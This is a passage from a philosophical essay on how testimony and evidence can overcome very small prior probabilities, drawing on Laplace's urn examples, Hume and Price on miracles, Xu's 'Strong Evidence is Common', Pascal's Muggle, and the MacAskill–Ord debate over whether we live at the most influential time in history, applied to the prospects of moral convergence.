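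Price overstated his case when he claimed that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". He applied this rule to reports of a ball's colour, where it can fail badly, as Laplace later showed with an urn that held a single white ball.

Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, identifies where Hume's rule goes wrong. He imagines a careless newspaper clerk who records the winning lottery number correctly 99 per cent of the time and otherwise writes a number at random. If the newspaper reports that your ticket has won, you should be 99 per cent confident that it has. Hume's rule compares the probability of your winning with the probability of any error, but it should use the probability of an error that names your ticket, because most errors would name somebody else's.

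Millican therefore revises the maxim. For testimony to make an improbable event more likely than not, a false report of that particular event must be less probable than the event itself. The record of the cards meets this condition. The probability of *S* is about one in 8 × 10<sup>67</sup>, and if the real order is different, the probability that the record shows *S* is about a tenth of that.

### Laplace's numbered tickets

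Laplace worked through a simpler case in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Someone draws a ticket from an urn of tickets numbered 1 to 1,000, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it is number 79. This could happen in two ways. The ticket might be number 79 and the witness truthful, which has a probability of 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9 in 10,000. Or the ticket might be one of the other 999, and the witness might lie and happen to choose 79 from the 999 false numbers, which has a probability of 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999, or 1 in 10,000. The first is nine times as probable, so the probability that the ticket is number 79 is 9/10, the same as the witness's reliability. Earman derives the same result for any number of tickets.

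Laplace then supposed that the witness has a motive to name 79, perhaps because he has bet on it. If he names it in one lie out of nine, instead of one in 999, the probability of a false announcement of 79 rises to 111 in 10,000. The posterior falls from 90 per cent to 9/120, or 7.5 per cent. The witness still lies only one time in ten, but the likelihood ratio drops from 8,991 to 81 because he is much more likely to name this ticket when he lies.

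Price had made the same point without the calculation. He observed that we would readily believe a report that number 1,500 came out first in a lottery, but would hesitate over a report that number 1 did, although both are equally probable. The second report makes a better story, so people have more reason to invent it. Similarly, friends who have bet on a number should be wary when someone who knows about the bet tells them that the number came up, but they could believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet.

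Hope for an extremely good future could have the same effect as a bet on number 79. If it leads people to predict such a future whatever the evidence, their predictions give little reason to expect it, even if those people are usually right about other things.

When witnesses make independent errors, agreement between them is strong evidence. In another of Laplace's examples, an urn holds 100 numbers, and two witnesses both say that number 2 was drawn. One witness is right nine times out of ten and the other seven times out of ten. If they have not colluded, the probability that they are right is 2,079/2,080. If the urn had held only two numbers, it would have been 21/22. The smaller prior leaves us more confident because two witnesses who are both wrong are much less likely to name the same number when there are 99 false ones than when there is only one.

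Many witnesses can together overcome a tiny prior even if each only answers yes or no. Charles Babbage argued in 1838 that enough independent witnesses could establish any event, however improbable, if each tells the truth more often than not. Earman shows that a weaker condition is enough when the witnesses are all equally reliable. Each only has to be more likely to report the event when it has happened than when it has not. If each is nine times as likely to do so, 166 witnesses would make an event with a prior of one in 100 factorial more likely than not. If each is only 1.1 times as likely, it would take 3,817. But these totals assume that the witnesses are completely independent. If there is a one in a million chance that a shared mistake would lead them all to report an event that had not happened, their agreement can never provide more than about 20 bits of evidence, however many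 there are.

### Names and other everyday evidence

Mark Xu's *Strong Evidence is Common* (2021) gives an everyday example. Someone once asked him his name, and he said "Mark Xu". He puts the prior odds that a person has this name at 1 to 1,000,000, which he considers generous. He guesses that, after hearing his answer, the other person would have accepted a bet at 20 to 1 that the name was on his driving licence. Moving from 1 to 1,000,000 to 20 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits of evidence.

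Xu works backwards from how confident he thinks the other person would have been, but we can also derive the figure directly, as with the cards. Suppose that one stranger in 21 gives a false name, chosen as if at random from about a million. Then someone who is called Mark Xu has a 20 in 21 chance of giving that name, and someone who isn't has about a one in 21 million chance. The ratio is about 20 million, as Xu estimated.

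Xu gives several similar examples. A Wikipedia page that names a country's capital is enormously strong evidence that the city is the capital, and so is a computer algebra program's output for the value of an expression. He also suggests that it could be fairly easy to get evidence that one is among the best 1 per cent of stock traders. That claim needs much less evidence, since a likelihood ratio of 99 to 1 would bring the odds to even. But a trader's profits don't narrow a million possibilities to one, as a name does, and several readers of Xu's post disputed whether he had obtained even the 24 bits of evidence.

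The table compares the main examples. Price did not say how reliable his lottery report was, so the last row assumes it is right 90 per cent of the time.

| What the report names | Prior | Evidence from the report | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket out of 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 13 bits | 90% |
| A stranger's name | about 1 in a million | 24 bits | 95% |
| The order of 52 cards | 1 in 8.07 × 10<sup>67</sup> | 229 bits | 90% |
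| The order of 100 cards | 1 in 9.3 × 10<sup>157</sup> | 528 bits | 90% |
| The order of 50,000 lottery tickets | 1 in 3.3 × 10<sup>213,236</sup> | about 708,000 bits | 90% |

### What "extraordinary evidence" means

The third premise echoes the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. According to Deming's *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016), the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the slogan in 1979 but never defined "extraordinary". Deming traces the idea to the debate about miracles and takes his definition from Hume. On this definition, a claim is extraordinary only if a massive amount of existing evidence directly contradicts it, and extraordinary evidence is simply a very large number of observations.

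By that standard, the claim that a shuffled pack is in a particular order is not extraordinary, because before the deal we have no evidence against any particular order. The claim that the future will be extremely good would not be extraordinary either, if the only thing against it were the small share of possible arrangements that are extremely good. It could still be extraordinary for another reason, for example if we had a great deal of historical evidence that societies do not converge on the good.

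Bayes' rule treats a low prior the same way whether it is low because of contrary evidence or because there are many alternatives. The rule also doesn't require many observations. One record of the order of a shuffled pack of cards provides as much evidence as about 72 independent witnesses whose reports each have a likelihood ratio of nine to one. Under the rule, the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence means only that longer odds against a claim call for a larger likelihood ratio, but Xu writes that "extraordinary evidence might be more common than you think".

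Laplace thought that extraordinary events need stronger proof, but that we can sometimes get it. He would not believe a man who said he had thrown a hundred dice and they had all landed on the same face. The chance of this is about one in 10<sup>77</sup>, smaller than the chance of a particular order of a 52-card deck. But if he saw the throw himself, checked the circumstances carefully and called in other people to look, he would accept the result without hesitation.

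A likelihood ratio of 10<sup>68</sup> requires evidence that would be almost impossible if the claim were false. Such strong evidence is still common, because the record always shows some order and provides about 229 bits in favour of whichever order it shows. But if we choose an order before the shuffle, the chance that the record will show it is only one in 52 factorial. Strong evidence for a particular improbable claim is therefore as rare as the prior implies.

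A defender of the base rate argument can use this, because "the future will be extremely good" is a claim we choose in advance. A consistent reasoner's prior must equal the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one. So if her prior is *p*, the chance that evidence will ever bring her to 90 per cent confidence is at most *p* ÷ 0.9. Someone who gives an extremely good future a probability of one in 100 factorial should be practically certain that she will never see convincing evidence for it.

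But that is a prediction about future evidence, and we already have some evidence. If matter were arranged at random, beings who can reason about what is good would be almost impossible, so their existence may be very strong evidence against random arrangement. However, it does not favour an extremely good future over a mediocre one that the same beings might build. To favour the extremely good future, we need evidence that would be much less likely if civilisation were heading for a mediocre one.

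## When a very small prior should still win

A record of a shuffled pack's order can overcome a prior of one in 52 factorial because a false record could show any of an enormous number of other orders. Most questions have far fewer wrong answers. After his example of numbered tickets in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace describes a second urn, where a report from the same witness is almost certainly false.

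### One white ball

The urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it is white. The probability that the ball is white and the witness is truthful is 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9 in 10,000. The probability that the ball is black and the witness is lying is 999/1,000 × 1/10, or 999 in 10,000. Given the announcement, the probability that the ball is white is therefore 9/1,008, or about 0.9 per cent.

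The witness is as reliable as he was with the tickets, and the prior is still one in 1,000. But when he lied about a ticket, he had 999 false numbers to choose from and would rarely pick 79. When he lies about a black ball, he can only make the improbable claim that it is white.

In an urn of a million balls with one white one, the posterior falls to 9 in 1,000,008, or about nine in a million. We can check this by imagining ten million draws, with the ball going back into the urn each time. About ten draws produce the white ball, and the witness correctly announces nine of them. The other 9,999,990 produce black balls, and he falsely calls about 999,999 of them white.

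| Number of tickets or balls | Probability of a ticket after the witness names it | Probability of the white ball after the witness announces it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.0009% |

The announcement of a white ball is still evidence, since it multiplies the odds by nine. But that is only about three bits, however many balls the urn holds. One formula covers both urns. Let *f* be the share of the witness's lies that make this particular claim:

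likelihood ratio = 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × *f*) = 9 ÷ *f*

*f* is 1 for the white ball, 1/999 for one of 1,000 tickets, and 1/9 for the witness who had bet on number 79. The weight of a report depends on how probable the same report would be if the claim were false, and the witness's general reliability only partly determines that probability.

Laplace was answering unnamed writers who, much like Price, thought that a good witness deserves the same trust whether the event is ordinary or extraordinary.

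An extraordinary claim does not become more probable when it is broken into ordinary parts. Laplace imagines one urn with a million white balls and another with a million black ones. Someone draws a ball from one urn, puts it into the other, and then draws a ball from that second urn. One witness reports that the first ball was white, another reports that the second was white, and each is right nine times out of ten. Neither report is surprising by itself. But if both are true, the second draw must have picked the one white ball from among a million black ones. The probability that both are true is about one in 222,000. Similarly, an optimist who finds each step towards an extremely good future believable still has to ask how likely the steps are to occur together.

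### The ceiling on evidence

The white ball illustrates a limit that applies to all evidence. Let *H* be a claim and *E* the evidence for it. The likelihood ratio is P(*E*, if *H* is true) ÷ P(*E*, if *H* is false). The top of this fraction is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. Therefore:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ P(*E*, if *H* is false)

If error, deceit or wishful thinking would produce the evidence one time in ten when the claim is false, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed ten to one. The limit rises to a million to one, or about 20 bits, if they would produce it only one time in a million. Making the witness more reliable about white balls would hardly help. If he always announced a white ball correctly but still lied about one black ball in ten, the ratio would rise only from nine to ten.

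The probabilities of the different ways of going wrong add up, and the most common one largely determines the upper limit on the likelihood ratio. Suppose that, if some claim is false, honest error would produce the evidence one time in 1,000, deceit one time in 10,000, and wishful thinking one time in 100. The total is 0.0111, so the ratio is at most about 90. Eliminating deceit would raise the limit only to about 91, while eliminating wishful thinking would raise it to about 900.

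The same rule applies to the record of the cards. If the real order is not *S*, the record has only a tiny chance of showing *S*, so the ceiling on its likelihood ratio is about 10 × 52 factorial, and its actual ratio is nine tenths of that. Evidence can make an event with a prior of one in 100 factorial more likely than not only if the chance of getting that evidence without the event, through any kind of error, is less than about one in 10<sup>158</sup>. No human witness is anywhere near that reliable on a yes-or-no question.

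### A pack in perfect order

Even with cards, the calculation fails for some reports. Suppose someone shuffles a pack, deals it, and reports that the cards came out in order, suit by suit, from two to ace. A fair shuffle is as likely to produce this order as any other, but pranksters and cheats are far more likely to choose it than a jumbled one.

Suppose that, among a million reports about supposedly shuffled packs, ten are jokes claiming the pack came out in perfect order, and one is a true report of perfect order in a pack that somebody secretly arranged. We would expect fair shuffles to produce only about 10<sup>-62</sup> true reports of perfect order. So a report of perfect order has a 10 in 11 chance of being a joke, a 1 in 11 chance of describing an arranged pack, and about a 1 in 10<sup>63</sup> chance of describing a fair shuffle.

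If we then examine the cards ourselves and find them in order, we can rule out the joke. We should be practically certain that the pack is in order and that a fair shuffle did not put it there. The tiny prior is therefore a reason to reject the fair shuffle as the explanation, not to doubt that the cards are in order. Similarly, no realistic evidence could convince us that matter had fallen into an extremely good arrangement by chance. An optimist needs evidence of a process that steers matter toward such an arrangement, which may have a much larger prior.

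MacAskill calls claims like the perfectly ordered pack "fishy", not just unlikely. A claim is fishy if a reasonably probable alternative would also explain the evidence for it, as a loaded die would explain ten fives in a row. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argued that we probably do not live at the most influential time ever, and he regards the claim that we do as fishy too.

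In *The Lottery Fallacy, Fine-Tuning, and the Multiverse*, Philip Goff gives an example in which the partner of the person who picked the lottery numbers wins at odds of a billion to one. Collusion is a better explanation than luck. If one person in 100,000 in that job would cheat for a partner, collusion is about 10,000 times as probable as luck.

### Replies to Xu

Most of Xu's examples of strong evidence, such as a stranger's name, resemble the numbered tickets. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a reply that is partly a parody, covers questions more like the white ball. In one example, someone asks the writer, "Are you evil?", and the writer says no. The denial provides about one bit of evidence at most, because evil people would usually say no too. If half of evil people admitted it and everyone who wasn't evil denied it, a denial would have a likelihood ratio of two to one, and if no evil people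 admitted it, a denial would provide no evidence.

According to the reply, strong evidence is common when sources are mostly honest and there are thousands or millions of plausible answers. Evidence is often weak when the source may be lying or foolish, especially if the question has only two answers. But evidence on a yes-or-no question can be strong if false alarms are rare. Suppose one ball is drawn from an urn of a million, only one of which is white. If a witness would mistake only one black ball in a billion for the white one, their report of a white ball makes it about 99.9 per cent probable that the ball is white.

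Collecting a lot of weak evidence may not make up for its weakness, because the pieces may be correlated. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, warned in a discussion of Xu's post that people become overconfident when they ignore these correlations. He was responding to the idea that a year of excellent returns shows that someone is among the best 1 per cent of traders. Markets can favour one strategy for a long time, so a year's success may reflect a single piece of luck. Suppose that each good month is 1.5 times as likely for an excellent trader as for an ordinary one. Twelve independent good months would give a likelihood ratio of about 130 to one. If the same market conditions produced all twelve, the ratio would still be only 1.5 to one.

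In the same discussion, Marcello Herreshoff suggested that strong evidence is much more common at the beginning of an investigation than at the end. Evidence often makes an improbable hypothesis worth considering, but less often makes a plausible one almost certain. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence. Because the forgery looks the same as a genuine licence, no licence can make us more than 99.9 per cent sure of its holder's name. Hearing the name took us from one in a million to about 95 per cent, which required 24 bits of evidence. Seeing a licence can add fewer than six more bits before we reach the 99.9 per cent limit.

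It may be hard even to justify singling out moral convergence as a hypothesis. The name on a licence is evidence for that name over a million others, but people usually arrive at the idea of an extremely good future by asking what they would like to happen, which provides no evidence that it will.

### Priors that no experience could overcome

Some priors are so small that, given the ceiling, no evidence could ever overcome them. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who claims to run our world as a computer simulation and offers to save a googolplex (10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup>) lives for five dollars. The listener gives this a probability of one in a googolplex because he thinks one person is so unlikely to affect that many others. The stranger then opens a gap in the sky. The listener accepts that the stranger has strange powers, but still refuses to believe the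 stranger could save so many lives. He says his own neurons would be more likely to rearrange themselves at random and fake the whole experience.

A few days later, a colleague shows the listener some simple equations that perfectly fit all the data on dark energy. The equations imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, and that our actions now affect whether those people will exist. The listener therefore has to reject the equations, however well they fit the data. Yudkowsky argues that a prior this small is practically the same as zero.

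He suggests, as an absurdly generous limit, that nothing a person could observe in a century would have a likelihood ratio above 10<sup>10<sup>26</sup></sup> to one. He points out that overcoming a prior of 10<sup>-68</sup> takes only about 226 bits of evidence. Overcoming a prior of one in 100 factorial takes about 525 bits. Both amounts are well within the limit, though that doesn't guarantee that we will find such evidence.

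The exact size of the share of extremely good arrangements matters a great deal for this problem, although the notes say it hardly matters. If an extremely good Earth needs each of its roughly 10<sup>50</sup> atoms to be in the right one of two states, the share is one in 2<sup>10<sup>50</sup></sup>, and overcoming it would take about 10<sup>50</sup> bits of evidence. Yudkowsky's generous limit allows only about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Someone who took that share as her prior could live on an extremely good Earth, study it for a hundred years, and still have to conclude that she was mistaken about it.

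Yudkowsky responds by questioning both the evidence and the prior. Suppose a claim "distinguished enough to be written down in advance" has a prior of 10<sup>-100</sup>, and we then find evidence favouring it by 10<sup>10</sup> to one. Mechanically applying Bayes' rule gives a posterior of about 10<sup>-90</sup>. But if the claim is false, the chance of finding evidence that strong is at most one in ten billion. With one opportunity a day, we should expect to wait at least 27 million years for it. If it turns up sooner, the evidence is probably weaker than it looks, or we chose the wrong prior.

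Yudkowsky does not think imagined evidence should raise a probability the way real evidence does. In his story, the stranger argues that anyone who would believe him after the sky opened must already give his offer a probability larger than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky admits that resisting this argument is inconsistent, but he thinks people with limited powers of reasoning cannot avoid some inconsistency. They have to give tiny probabilities to most of an endless list of hypotheses, or the total would exceed 1, and they should reconsider one only when real evidence turns up.

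A defender of the base rate argument could use this to dismiss the thought experiment about God's announcement, since God has made no such announcement. But Yudkowsky's reason applies to an extremely good future only if that future is one of endlessly many possibilities and nothing favours it over the others. Anyone who already expects people to aim at the good has a reason to treat it differently.

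### Which urn does moral convergence resemble?

The closest match may be another of Laplace's urns. It holds many numbered tickets, and the witness has a strong interest in announcing the highest number. Laplace used it against a version of Pascal's wager in which witnesses claim that God has promised them infinitely many happy lives. He argued that if they are lying, they have every reason to promise as much as possible. Suppose the urn holds a million tickets, the witness lies one time in ten, and half of his lies name the highest number. If he announces that number, the likelihood ratio is 18 to one, but the probability that he is right is only about one in 56,000.

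There are many possible futures, just as there are many lottery tickets, and hope gives forecasters a motive to predict an extremely good one. But some forecasters wrongly predict disaster or stagnation instead. If one mistaken forecast in ten were of an extremely good future, a forecaster who was right nine times out of ten would provide a likelihood ratio of 90 to one by predicting such a future. This is stronger evidence than in the white ball case, but it is still less than seven bits.

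We also can't assume that forecasters are right nine times out of ten, because forecasts of the distant future have no track record. We can't observe that future the way we can look at dealt cards, so we have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how societies have changed and how people reason about ethics. We might see much the same evidence in a civilisation heading for a mediocre future.

Hopeful people may also find encouragement in whatever happens, seeing moral progress if societies become kinder and a painful but useful lesson if they become crueller. But by Bayes' rule, growing kindness can support moral convergence only if growing cruelty would count against it, so someone equally encouraged by either learns nothing about convergence from what happens. Forethought's essay on convergence rejects two common reasons for optimism, the extent of present moral agreement and the moral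 progress made so far.

But it would be a mistake to dismiss every reason for optimism as wishful thinking. Pessimists can be biased too, and Yudkowsky warns against accepting a small prior without question and then finding clever reasons to doubt everything that might overcome it. A person who does this can never learn that she was wrong, even if her prior was only one in a million. We have to estimate case by case how likely hope was to produce a piece of evidence, and that chance will be lower for evidence that hopeful people did not expect or want.

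Some evidence about convergence could also resemble the tickets. Suppose two civilisations with very different origins and no contact gave the same answers to 40 difficult moral questions. If each answer were an independent coin toss, the chance of this would be about one in a trillion. The agreement would be strong evidence against the random walk hypothesis, but much weaker evidence that the answers were correct, because competition might have pushed both civilisations towards the same mistakes.

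These difficulties are fatal only if the prior really is astronomically small. With a prior of one in 100 factorial, we would need 166 independent reports, each as weak as the one about the white ball, to make an extremely good future more likely than not.

The earlier example with drift and successful reflection gave an extremely good outcome a probability of one in 40. One report of the same strength would raise this to about 19 per cent, and a second, independent report would raise it to about 68 per cent. So whether the evidence for moral convergence is too weak depends mainly on whether the right prior is closer to one in 40 or to one in 100 factorial.

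## Doubt about the prior itself

A prior of one in 100 factorial comes from an argument that could be wrong. Even someone who has checked every step and found no mistake should allow some chance that they missed one. If the prior is small enough, that chance matters far more than the prior does.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem in safety reports about possible catastrophes. When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, that is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound, and read the bar as "given". Then:

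P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the report looks so solid that we give it only a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that even if it is unsound, the catastrophe has only a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the report is unsound and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a far better explanation than a one in a billion accident.

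The effect is more dramatic with smaller numbers. Suppose an argument gives *X* a probability of 10<sup>-100</sup>, but has a 5 per cent chance of being unsound, in which case *X* has a probability of 10 per cent. Then:

P(*X*) = 10<sup>-100</sup> × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005

The answer is one in 200, and it would be the same if the argument had given *X* a probability of 10<sup>-1000</sup> or zero. If we would have given *X* a probability of 10 per cent without the argument, it has still made *X* 20 times less probable. But an argument with a 5 per cent chance of being unsound can't reduce the probability by more than that, however small the probability it gives.

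### How often arguments fail

Some people feared, for example, that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> at an Oxford conference. We could adopt that figure as our own only if the chance that the physics is wrong and disaster follows were also below 10<sup>-40</sup>, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure.

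Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers as a rough lower limit on the rate of serious error. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The chance of error also grows with the length of an argument. A safety analysis for an earlier collider used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole analysis would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being unsound.

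An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was too low because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the yield was 15 megatons rather than the 4 to 8 they expected.

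The base rate argument is vulnerable in its calculation, its model and its theory. The notes' figure for the share of extremely good arrangements is a guess rather than a calculation. Models of that share depend heavily on whether the requirements for a good outcome are independent. The theory that turns the share into a probability is the weakest part, so giving the argument only a 5 per cent chance of being unsound is very generous.

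Doubt about an argument can in general lower a probability as easily as raise it, but when the argument's own figure is close to zero, there is almost no room to lower it. Ord and colleagues accept that they could be mistaken too, and apply the formula to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that we should accept a report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10 per cent chance that they are right to replace it with one in a million. The combined probability is about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

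A defender can reduce the doubt by finding other arguments for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 5 per cent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 400. But the base rate argument's two versions, one about arrangements of matter and one about goals, both get their probabilities by counting possibilities, so if one is unsound, the other probably is too.

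P(*X* | not *A*) is the hardest number to estimate, since an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Working backwards can help. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument against moral convergence is unsound. For convergence to have an overall probability of at most one in a billion, its probability if the argument is unsound would have to be at most one in 50 million. Few people who had given up the base rate argument would be so certain that civilisations won't converge on the good.

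### Philosophical agnosticism

*Should we expect moral convergence?* contains an argument for convergence that also relies on our fallibility. According to philosophical agnosticism, philosophy is so difficult that no amount of argument could justify giving moral convergence a probability below 1 per cent. (The notes have "is false" here, but the argument only works with "is true".) The author thinks 1 per cent would be enough for most people to favour preventing extinction over improving the future that survivors would have.

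The author is reluctant to rely on a probability that is high only because a lower one would seem overconfident. The author is much more sympathetic to admitting that we have no idea whether moral convergence is true, and investing significantly in both causes.

This reluctance is justified, because a minimum of 1 per cent cannot apply to every claim in a difficult subject. We could list 200 incompatible goals on which civilisations might converge. Giving convergence on each goal a probability of at least 1 per cent would bring the total to at least 200 per cent, when it cannot exceed 100. An agnostic therefore needs a reason to apply the minimum to moral convergence and not to convergence on some other goal on the list.

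The formula shows that doubt about an argument against a claim contributes little to the claim's probability unless we would have some reason to believe the claim without that argument. For example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that our argument against civilisations converging on turning planets into gravel is unsound. Without the argument, we would still have no reason to expect them to do this. If we then gave the claim a probability of one in a billion, our doubt would contribute only one in 20 billion to its total probability.

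Ord and colleagues give a similar answer to the objection that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that a falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also accept that some very small probabilities are reliable. As Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody could run a lottery if we could never correctly predict probabilities below one in a million.

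The difficulty of philosophy is a reason to raise P(not *A*), but not P(*X* | not *A*). If there is a 5 per cent chance that the case against moral convergence is unsound, an agnostic who wants to give convergence a 1 per cent chance overall must give it a 20 per cent chance in that event. If the chance that the case is unsound is 50 per cent, 2 per cent is enough. Either figure needs positive support that convergence on gravel lacks, such as the possibility that moral truth attracts reasoning beings as mathematical truth does.

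A probability with this kind of support avoids the author's complaint, because it is not high merely to avoid overconfidence. But it is still unstable, because halving either of two numbers that nobody knows well would halve it. That makes the suggestion of investing in both causes attractive, but we still need rough probabilities to decide how much to give each. Suppose the good that each cause does grows with the square root of what we spend on it. If one does twice as much good as the other for the same spending, it should get 80 per cent of the money, and if it does a thousand times as much, it should get all but about a millionth. A fairly even split therefore makes sense only if we think the two causes are about equally promising.

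### The most influential time in history

The best-documented dispute over a tiny prior in this literature is about a different claim, that resources spent directly on improving the long-run future can do more good now than at any other time. MacAskill asked whether this is true in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). If a later time will be more influential, people who care about the long run have a reason to invest their money and pass it on.

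His main argument has the same structure as the base rate argument. If civilisation lasts for *n* centuries, only one of them is the most influential, so the prior probability that it is this century is 1/*n*. He first put the prior at one in a million, because a 0.01 per cent chance of surviving for a trillion years gives an expected future of at least a million centuries. He later wrote that he had stated this badly, and that the 1/*n* prior applies only if we assume that civilisation lasts for *n* centuries.

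He then argued that the evidence is too weak to overcome such a prior. The most influential century would surely seem influential to the people living in it, but so would some others, such as the centuries of the Reformation and the world wars. If one ordinary century in 100 seems this influential, the likelihood ratio is at most 100 to one, because of the ceiling on evidence. That would raise a prior of one in 100,000 only to about one in 1,000. His own posterior was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable".

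In a 2022 chapter, MacAskill restated the claim as being that we are among the most influential people ever, say the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He took the prior from the self-sampling assumption, under which each of us should start by reasoning as if we were a random member of the whole population. If there are a trillion trillion people to come, the prior is one in 10<sup>18</sup>, about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. If there are only 100 trillion, it is one in 100 million.

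Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten would take a likelihood ratio of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a ratio of about three. MacAskill doubted that informal arguments about future technology deserved much more weight than such a trial.

### Ord's alternative prior

Ord, commenting on the original post, objected that the conclusion depended mostly on the prior. He thought the prior should favour early times because some decisive events prevent later ones. If humanity dies out, or one set of values gains permanent control, no later century can decide the future in the same way.

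Suppose every century has the same unknown chance of such an event, and every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is initially equally likely. After *n* centuries without the event, the probability that it will happen in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). The same rule gives a 99 per cent chance of another A after 98 in a row. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives this century a probability of one in 2,002.

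Ord preferred to measure history in lives instead of years. About a twentieth of the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the probability to about 5 per cent. The version he favoured treats very high and very low chances as more likely than those in between, and gives 2.5 per cent.

MacAskill replied that Ord's rule gives strange answers to similar questions. It would have given the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions of people would follow. If there were only three people in history, their probabilities of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, although one of them must be the most influential. The rule also gives different results depending on whether we start counting at the origin of our species or at the industrial revolution. And it gives the permanent victory of fascist values the same probability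 as the permanent victory of any values at all, because neither has happened yet.

Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength, since one very strong person does not prevent a stronger one from appearing later. He would also adjust it for how likely each kind of event initially seemed. He thought MacAskill's method was the one that proved too much, because it almost ruled out extinction or permanent control by one set of values in the next century. But he conceded that his own rule had a problem. Applied from the beginning of our species, it gives only a one in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the decisive event.

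Another commenter suggested testing the priors against the past. A prior like MacAskill's would have made it very unlikely that people would first reach the Moon within humanity's first million years, while a prior like Ord's would have made it very unlikely that they would take so long. Both fit history badly, so the failure of one does not much support the other.

### Being early

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that most of the improbability comes from living so early rather than from living at an influential time. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, a random person has about a one in 10<sup>13</sup> chance of being among the first 100 billion. He roughly estimates that a tenth of the people born so far are alive today, so living in the most influential century is only about ten times less probable than living as early as we seem to.

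Anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that we are influential should demand nearly as much evidence that we are early in human history. Without that evidence, the natural conclusion is that humanity's future will be short or that we live in a simulation. But if we do have good evidence that we are early, it has already overcome most of the tiny prior on our being influential. Our having unusual influence is then much less surprising, since a small population on one planet can still die out all at once.

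Shlegeris added that MacAskill's argument also counts against investing for the distant future. Money invested earliest has the longest time to grow, so if such investment worked, people alive now would have exceptional influence after all.

MacAskill treated our early position as evidence, along with rapid economic growth and everyone still living on one planet. Gregory Lewis, another participant in the debate, found this hard to reconcile with the range of priors in the chapter. The priors of one in 100 million and one in 10<sup>18</sup> differ by ten orders of magnitude, so the same evidence should lead to very different posteriors. Reaching a posterior of 0.1 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 from the first prior and 10<sup>15</sup> from the second.

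MacAskill answered that these facts about our situation together provide an enormous update, and that he had not meant to sound confident about the result. Lewis then asked why other informal arguments should be so much weaker. If informal arguments can multiply the odds by 100,000, perhaps arguments about a particular danger could multiply them by another 100, which would raise 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

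### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022) objects in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive for a very long time. People who think we live at a decisive moment usually think so because humanity might soon die out. If we knew MacAskill's version was true, we would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction.

Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected number of future people be astronomical. This makes a huge difference to the prior. Let *N* be the number of present and future people, in millions. Under the self-sampling assumption, the prior is the expected value of 1/*N*, not 1 divided by the expected value of *N*.

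Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, and a 90 per cent chance that *N* is 10<sup>18</sup>. Dividing 1 by the expected value of *N* gives about one in 10<sup>18</sup>. The expected value of 1/*N* is about 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, which is 13 orders of magnitude higher.

This corrects the arithmetic, but nearly all of the new probability comes from the case where humanity has no long future to influence. The chapter also gives a reason to consider the case where humanity does have one. MacAskill thinks the philosopher Derek Parfit, who called our time the hinge of history, would have said that if we survive the next few centuries, we are among the most influential people ever. Anyone who accepts this and does not think extinction is almost certain must also give MacAskill's version a substantial probability. The tiny prior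 for that version therefore still challenges people like Parfit, even though it applies to only part of what they believe.

| Claim and method | Prior |
|---|---|
| This is the most influential of an expected million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| We are among the million most influential of 100 trillion people | 1 in 100 million |
| We are among the million most influential of a trillion trillion people | 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> |
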